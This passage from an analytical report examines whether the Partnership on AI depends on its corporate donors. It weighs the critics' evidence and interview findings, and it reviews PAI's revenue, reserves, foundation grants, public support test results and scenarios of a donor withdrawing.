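The tobacco comparison shows how a funder can mislead the public by choosing the research questions, without falsifying any results, but it does not show that PAI's donors have done this. Historians know how the tobacco committee worked because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that, when they wrote, no lawsuit had forced technology companies to do the same. They argue that the technology companies' money distorts research, but do not claim that the companies intend this.

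Other critics have even less evidence. Green (2021) writes in a footnote to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that PAI's civil society partners "do not appear to have significant influence", and cites only the resignation letter. Etulain and colleagues quote the same letter and say that their interviewees raised similar themes, but give no further example from PAI. Even the two original sources were connected, because the fund that Etulain and colleagues were evaluating had supported both the Media Lab and Access Now. The number of publications that criticise PAI therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is.

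*Shared responsibility, unequal power*, an article on digital governance in the European Union, finds that arrangements of this kind tend in practice to favour industry and technical experts over groups that represent the public. This makes the critics' account of PAI more plausible, though it is not evidence about PAI.

Neither dispute shows a donor asking or ordering PAI to change a text. The critics' argument doesn't require such evidence, but without it outsiders cannot easily distinguish the effect of company money from that of ordinary compromise. The most telling evidence would be a draft that PAI's academics and non-profits broadly supported and that PAI softened after companies objected. In the bail case the experts disagreed among themselves, and no such draft has come to light on facial recognition.

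### Interviews about PAI's work on synthetic media

Leibowicz's more recent study draws on a wider range of people. She interviewed 23, for about an hour each. Thirteen worked for organisations that had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge or in PAI's Synthetic Media Framework: seven in industry, three in the media and three in civil society. The other ten were government policymakers in Europe and North America, whom she included partly because they might be more critical of PAI.

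Leibowicz was also a full-time PAI employee who had worked there since it began and had led both of the projects she was studying, all of which she discloses at length. She did the research in her own time for a doctorate at Oxford, and PAI had no editorial control over it. *Policy & Internet* published a version in 2026, according to the Social Science Research Council's listing for Leibowicz (2026), in *Regulating Reality*. Her position probably helped her get candid interviews, but it may also have discouraged people from criticising PAI to her. The choice of interviewees matters more, because the 13 came from organisations that had chosen to work with PAI, and the study could not capture the views of those who had given up on it.

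The framework is mixed evidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI all make tools that generate images or video, so PAI cannot have a general rule against giving advice on its members' products. But the advice is voluntary, and much of it concerns labels and other ways of telling people how a video was made or edited. Ochigame would expect companies to accept guidance like that.

Several interviewees doubted that such guidance could do much by itself. One person from industry, who had worked on voluntary commitments, called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". The same person was surprised at how hard it was to get companies to agree on even a minimum, and remarked on "how loud money is" in the field. An interviewee from the media said that the companies that control people's screens closely guard the space on them, which makes a common system of labels difficult. These remarks suggest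 that companies' commercial interests limited what the group could achieve. They do not show which organisations got their way over the text, and Leibowicz leaves the question of how such groups handle differences in power to future research.

One civil society participant commented directly on PAI's independence, saying that PAI is "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there is "just enough distance" and PAI understands it would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry. This is only one person's opinion, but the person was talking to a PAI employee and could easily have said something kinder.

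## What the accounts show about dependence on companies

PAI's critics and defenders disagree about how much it depends on its corporate donors. Its accounts suggest that it could probably keep operating for years after losing any one of them, but would have to shrink drastically within a year or two if most of them left at once.

### Income, spending and reserves

The figures below come from the tax returns that ProPublica has collected. The last column shows how many months of that year's spending PAI's net assets would have covered.

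| Year | Revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 | 96 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 | 56 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 | 21 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 | 17 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 | 14 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 | 12 |
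| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 | 10 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 | 10 |

ProPublica had no return for 2025 as of June 2026. That was not unusual, since PAI signed its 2024 return only in November 2025.

PAI took in $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million, because it had hardly any staff. By the end of 2018 it had net assets of $13.9 million. It paid its first executive director, Terah Lyons, about $34,000 in 2017, which suggests that she started late in the year.

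Some of this money was probably meant for later years. The founding companies gave multi-year grants, and a charity normally records an unconditional multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. PAI then ran five deficits in a row, totalling $7.3 million, but these may look worse than they were because PAI was partly spending money that donors had meant for those years.

Still, PAI could not have gone on like this indefinitely. Its net assets had fallen to $6.6 million by the end of 2023, and donors had restricted $1.0 million of that to particular purposes or periods. The remaining $5.6 million would have paid for a little over eight months of work.

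In 2024 contributions rose by 43 per cent, from $5.9 million to $8.4 million, and PAI had its first surplus in six years. It ended the year with about ten months of spending in reserve, none of it restricted by donors. That is comfortably more than the three to six months charities often aim for, but it depends on one good year. If contributions had stayed at their 2023 level, PAI would have lost about $1.9 million.

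PAI had reserves of $13.9 million shortly after its staff drafted the bail statement, and $12.0 million at the end of 2020, the year Access Now resigned. An immediate need for cash therefore does not explain its caution in the disputes over bail tools and facial recognition. But its revenue had dropped by 40 per cent in 2019 and it was spending more than it earned, so its managers knew they would need companies to keep giving.

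### The corporate share

Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2025), the annual report for 2024, gives the sources of revenue as 80 per cent corporate, 14 per cent philanthropic and 6 per cent other. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) gives the split for the following year as 53 per cent corporate and 47 per cent philanthropic.

PAI reports the same percentages, 80, 14 and 6, for its 2024 revenue and its 2024 spending, so someone may have copied the numbers from one chart to the other. The revenue chart is probably right, because the tax return partly supports it. PAI received $523,230 in rent that year, apparently from subletting office space. This was 5.8 per cent of its revenue, close to the 6 per cent it labels "other".

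If it is, companies gave about $7.2 million in 2024. This is more than PAI received from all its donors in 2023, so companies must have increased their giving by at least $1.3 million. PAI does not explain the increase. Microsoft's gift for the SAIGE Fund may account for some of it, if PAI recorded the money in 2024.

Companies probably gave less in 2025 than the $7.2 million they gave in 2024. Their share of revenue was 53 per cent, so matching that amount would have required total revenue of about $13.6 million, and PAI has never taken in more than $10.2 million in a year. Foundations probably gave more. If total revenue stayed at its 2024 level, they would have given about $4.2 million, up from $1.3 million in 2024.

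The change may not last, because a three-year foundation grant can raise the philanthropic share in the year PAI records it and add nothing in the next two. PAI does not explain how it classifies the charitable arms of companies. Google.org and the MetLife Foundation are Partners, and if either gives money that PAI counts as philanthropy, the 47 per cent figure overstates PAI's independence from business.

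There is no comparable figure for 2023. Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024) divides that year's $8 million of spending into $5.2 million for programmes, research and policy, $1.7 million for administration and $1.1 million for "partnership development", but it does not break down the income. It lists 19 Partners from industry, 26 from academia and 74 from civil society, a group in which PAI then included OpenAI. Even if the 19 industry Partners had given all the contributions PAI received in 2023, they would have averaged only about $300,000 each.

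"Largely corporate" was therefore a fair description of PAI's income in 2024. For 2025, "about half corporate" is more accurate.

### What foundations have given

The MacArthur Foundation has supported PAI since its first year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists five grants:

| Year | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
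| 2017 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | General operations |
| 2019 | $5,000 | 1 month | Event on AI ethics at a research conference |
| 2020 | $800,000 | 2 years 6 months | General operations |
| 2022 | $750,000 | 3 years | General operations |
| 2025 | $750,000 | 3 years 2 months | General operations |

MacArthur's grants total $3.3 million. It has been a loyal donor, but its grants are too small to replace the companies' money. Those made before 2025 equal about 4 per cent of the $59.6 million that PAI took in from 2017 to 2024. The amount granted for each year has also fallen, from $500,000 at the start to about $240,000 now.

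Other foundations have given money for more specific purposes. Granted AI, a database compiled from foundations' tax filings, lists payments from the Ford Foundation in every year from 2021 to 2024. Most were for $100,000 to $125,000 and were meant to give workers a voice in how AI develops. In 2023 Ford also gave $400,000 for a programme on openness and transparency in AI. The Knight Foundation paid $200,000 in both 2022 and 2023 for standards on the use of AI in journalism, particularly by local newsrooms. The Annie E. Casey Foundation gave $250,000 in 2024 simply to support PAI. The database repeats several entries, which could be duplicates or separate payments, so its total of $4 million from four foundations is unreliable.

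The clearest evidence in PAI's accounts of donors shaping its agenda involves foundations rather than companies. PAI's rule against earmarking applies to its main corporate funding, so foundations can still pay for particular projects. In 2023 PAI published guidelines on sharing the economic gains from AI, a subject the Ford Foundation was funding, and a ten-step guide to AI for newsrooms, a subject the Knight Foundation was funding.

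Foundations do not necessarily have more influence than companies. When a foundation earmarks a grant, there is a public record of what it wanted, but there is no such record when a company gives general support. The foundations may also have widened PAI's agenda, since companies that sell AI to employers have little reason to commission work on how it might harm employees. Still, Lama Nachman of Intel, a PAI Director, called the economic guidelines "a helpful resource", which suggests that the work the foundations funded was not hostile to the industry.

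The most recent large grant came from Humanity AI, a fund that pools money from several philanthropies. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced that it had received $500,000 in the fund's first round, for work on transparency and accountability. That would cover about three weeks of PAI's spending at the 2024 rate.

### The public support test

US tax law includes a test of whether a charity depends too heavily on a few donors. A charity of PAI's type normally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. If it fails both this test and a more flexible one, the IRS can treat it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules.

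"The public" here includes companies and private foundations, but their gifts count only up to a limit. The charity adds up what each donor gave over the five years and excludes any amount above 2 per cent of its total support. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full.

From 2020 to 2024 PAI had total support of $35.04 million, made up of $33.35 million in contributions and $1.70 million in rent, interest and other income. In its return for 2024, the Partnership on AI reports $14.99 million in gifts above the limit. The calculation is:

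- limit for each donor: 2% × $35.04 million ≈ $701,000
- public support: $33.35 million − $14.99 million ≈ $18.36 million
- result: $18.36 million ÷ $35.04 million ≈ 52.4%

PAI easily passed the public support test, with a result slightly above the previous year's 50.4 per cent. With the same total support, it could have received $6.7 million less from the public and still reached one third. The test therefore puts little pressure on PAI to find more donors.

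The excluded $14.99 million is 45 per cent of all contributions. It includes money from foundations as well as companies, so it is not the share that big technology companies gave. MacArthur's grants of 2020 and 2022, for example, came to $1.55 million. Only $701,000 of that counts as public support, and the other $849,000 is excluded, as it would be if Amazon had given it. A company that gave $100,000 a year would stay below the limit, and all its money would count as public support. The test measures how concentrated PAI's funding is, so it can't establish how much of the funding is corporate or how much control companies have.

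It does allow a rough estimate of what large donors give. Each donor above the limit contributed $701,000 plus its share of the excess, so if there were *n* of them, together they gave

$14.99 million + *n* × $0.701 million.

PAI does not publish the number of such donors. Ten would have given about $22 million between them, or two thirds of all contributions, at an average of $440,000 a year each. Fifteen would have given about three quarters, at an average of $340,000 a year each. There cannot have been more than 26, because their gifts would then exceed everything PAI received. A fairly small group clearly supplied much of the money, though some donors may have given far more than the average.

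### What outsiders cannot see

PAI does not name the companies in that group in its accounts, and it thanks its funders in its annual reports without giving amounts. Outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft gives $50,000 a year or $2 million, or whether a company cut its contribution after a report it disliked. A pattern of cuts after critical reports would be much stronger evidence for the critics' case than anything they have found so far.

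Foundation grants are easier to trace because foundations report them in their tax filings. No similar public list exists for gifts from Apple or Meta, so outsiders know less about corporate donors, whose influence worries them more.

PAI is entitled to keep each company's contribution private, as many charities do. But it could publish the contributions in ranges, such as $100,000 to $250,000, without revealing much about any company's business. This would show whether PAI depends on two or three companies or on twenty.

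### An illustration: losing a large donor

Suppose that one company had withdrawn before 2024 and that PAI had neither replaced the money nor cut its spending. The size of the lost gift is an assumption because the real amounts are private. Estimates from the public support test suggest that $500,000 a year is plausible for a large donor and $1 million would be unusually high.

| | Actual 2024 | Without a $500,000 donor | Without a $1 million donor |
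|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.02m | $8.52m | $8.02m |
| Expenses | $8.37m | $8.37m | $8.37m |
| Surplus or deficit | +$0.65m | +$0.15m | −$0.35m |

PAI would still have had a surplus after losing the smaller donor. Losing the larger one would have left a deficit of about $350,000, which its reserves could have covered for about 20 years. It could also have closed the deficit by cutting two jobs. In 2024 it spent $5.8 million on pay and benefits for 28 employees, or about $208,000 each.

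Losing $1 million would have been harder to absorb in a bad year like 2023, when PAI already had a deficit of $1.55 million. The deficit would have grown to $2.55 million. PAI's reserves at the end of 2024 could have covered deficits of that size for almost three years. That is long enough to look for other donors, though its managers would probably have had to make cuts well before the reserves ran out.

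If PAI had lost all its corporate money in 2024, it would have kept only about $1.8 million of its revenue, and its reserves would have run out in 13 months at the same rate of spending. With the 2025 split between corporate and other funding applied to the 2024 budget, the reserves would have lasted 21 months. One company acting alone therefore has little financial influence over PAI, unless PAI's managers fear that other companies would leave too.
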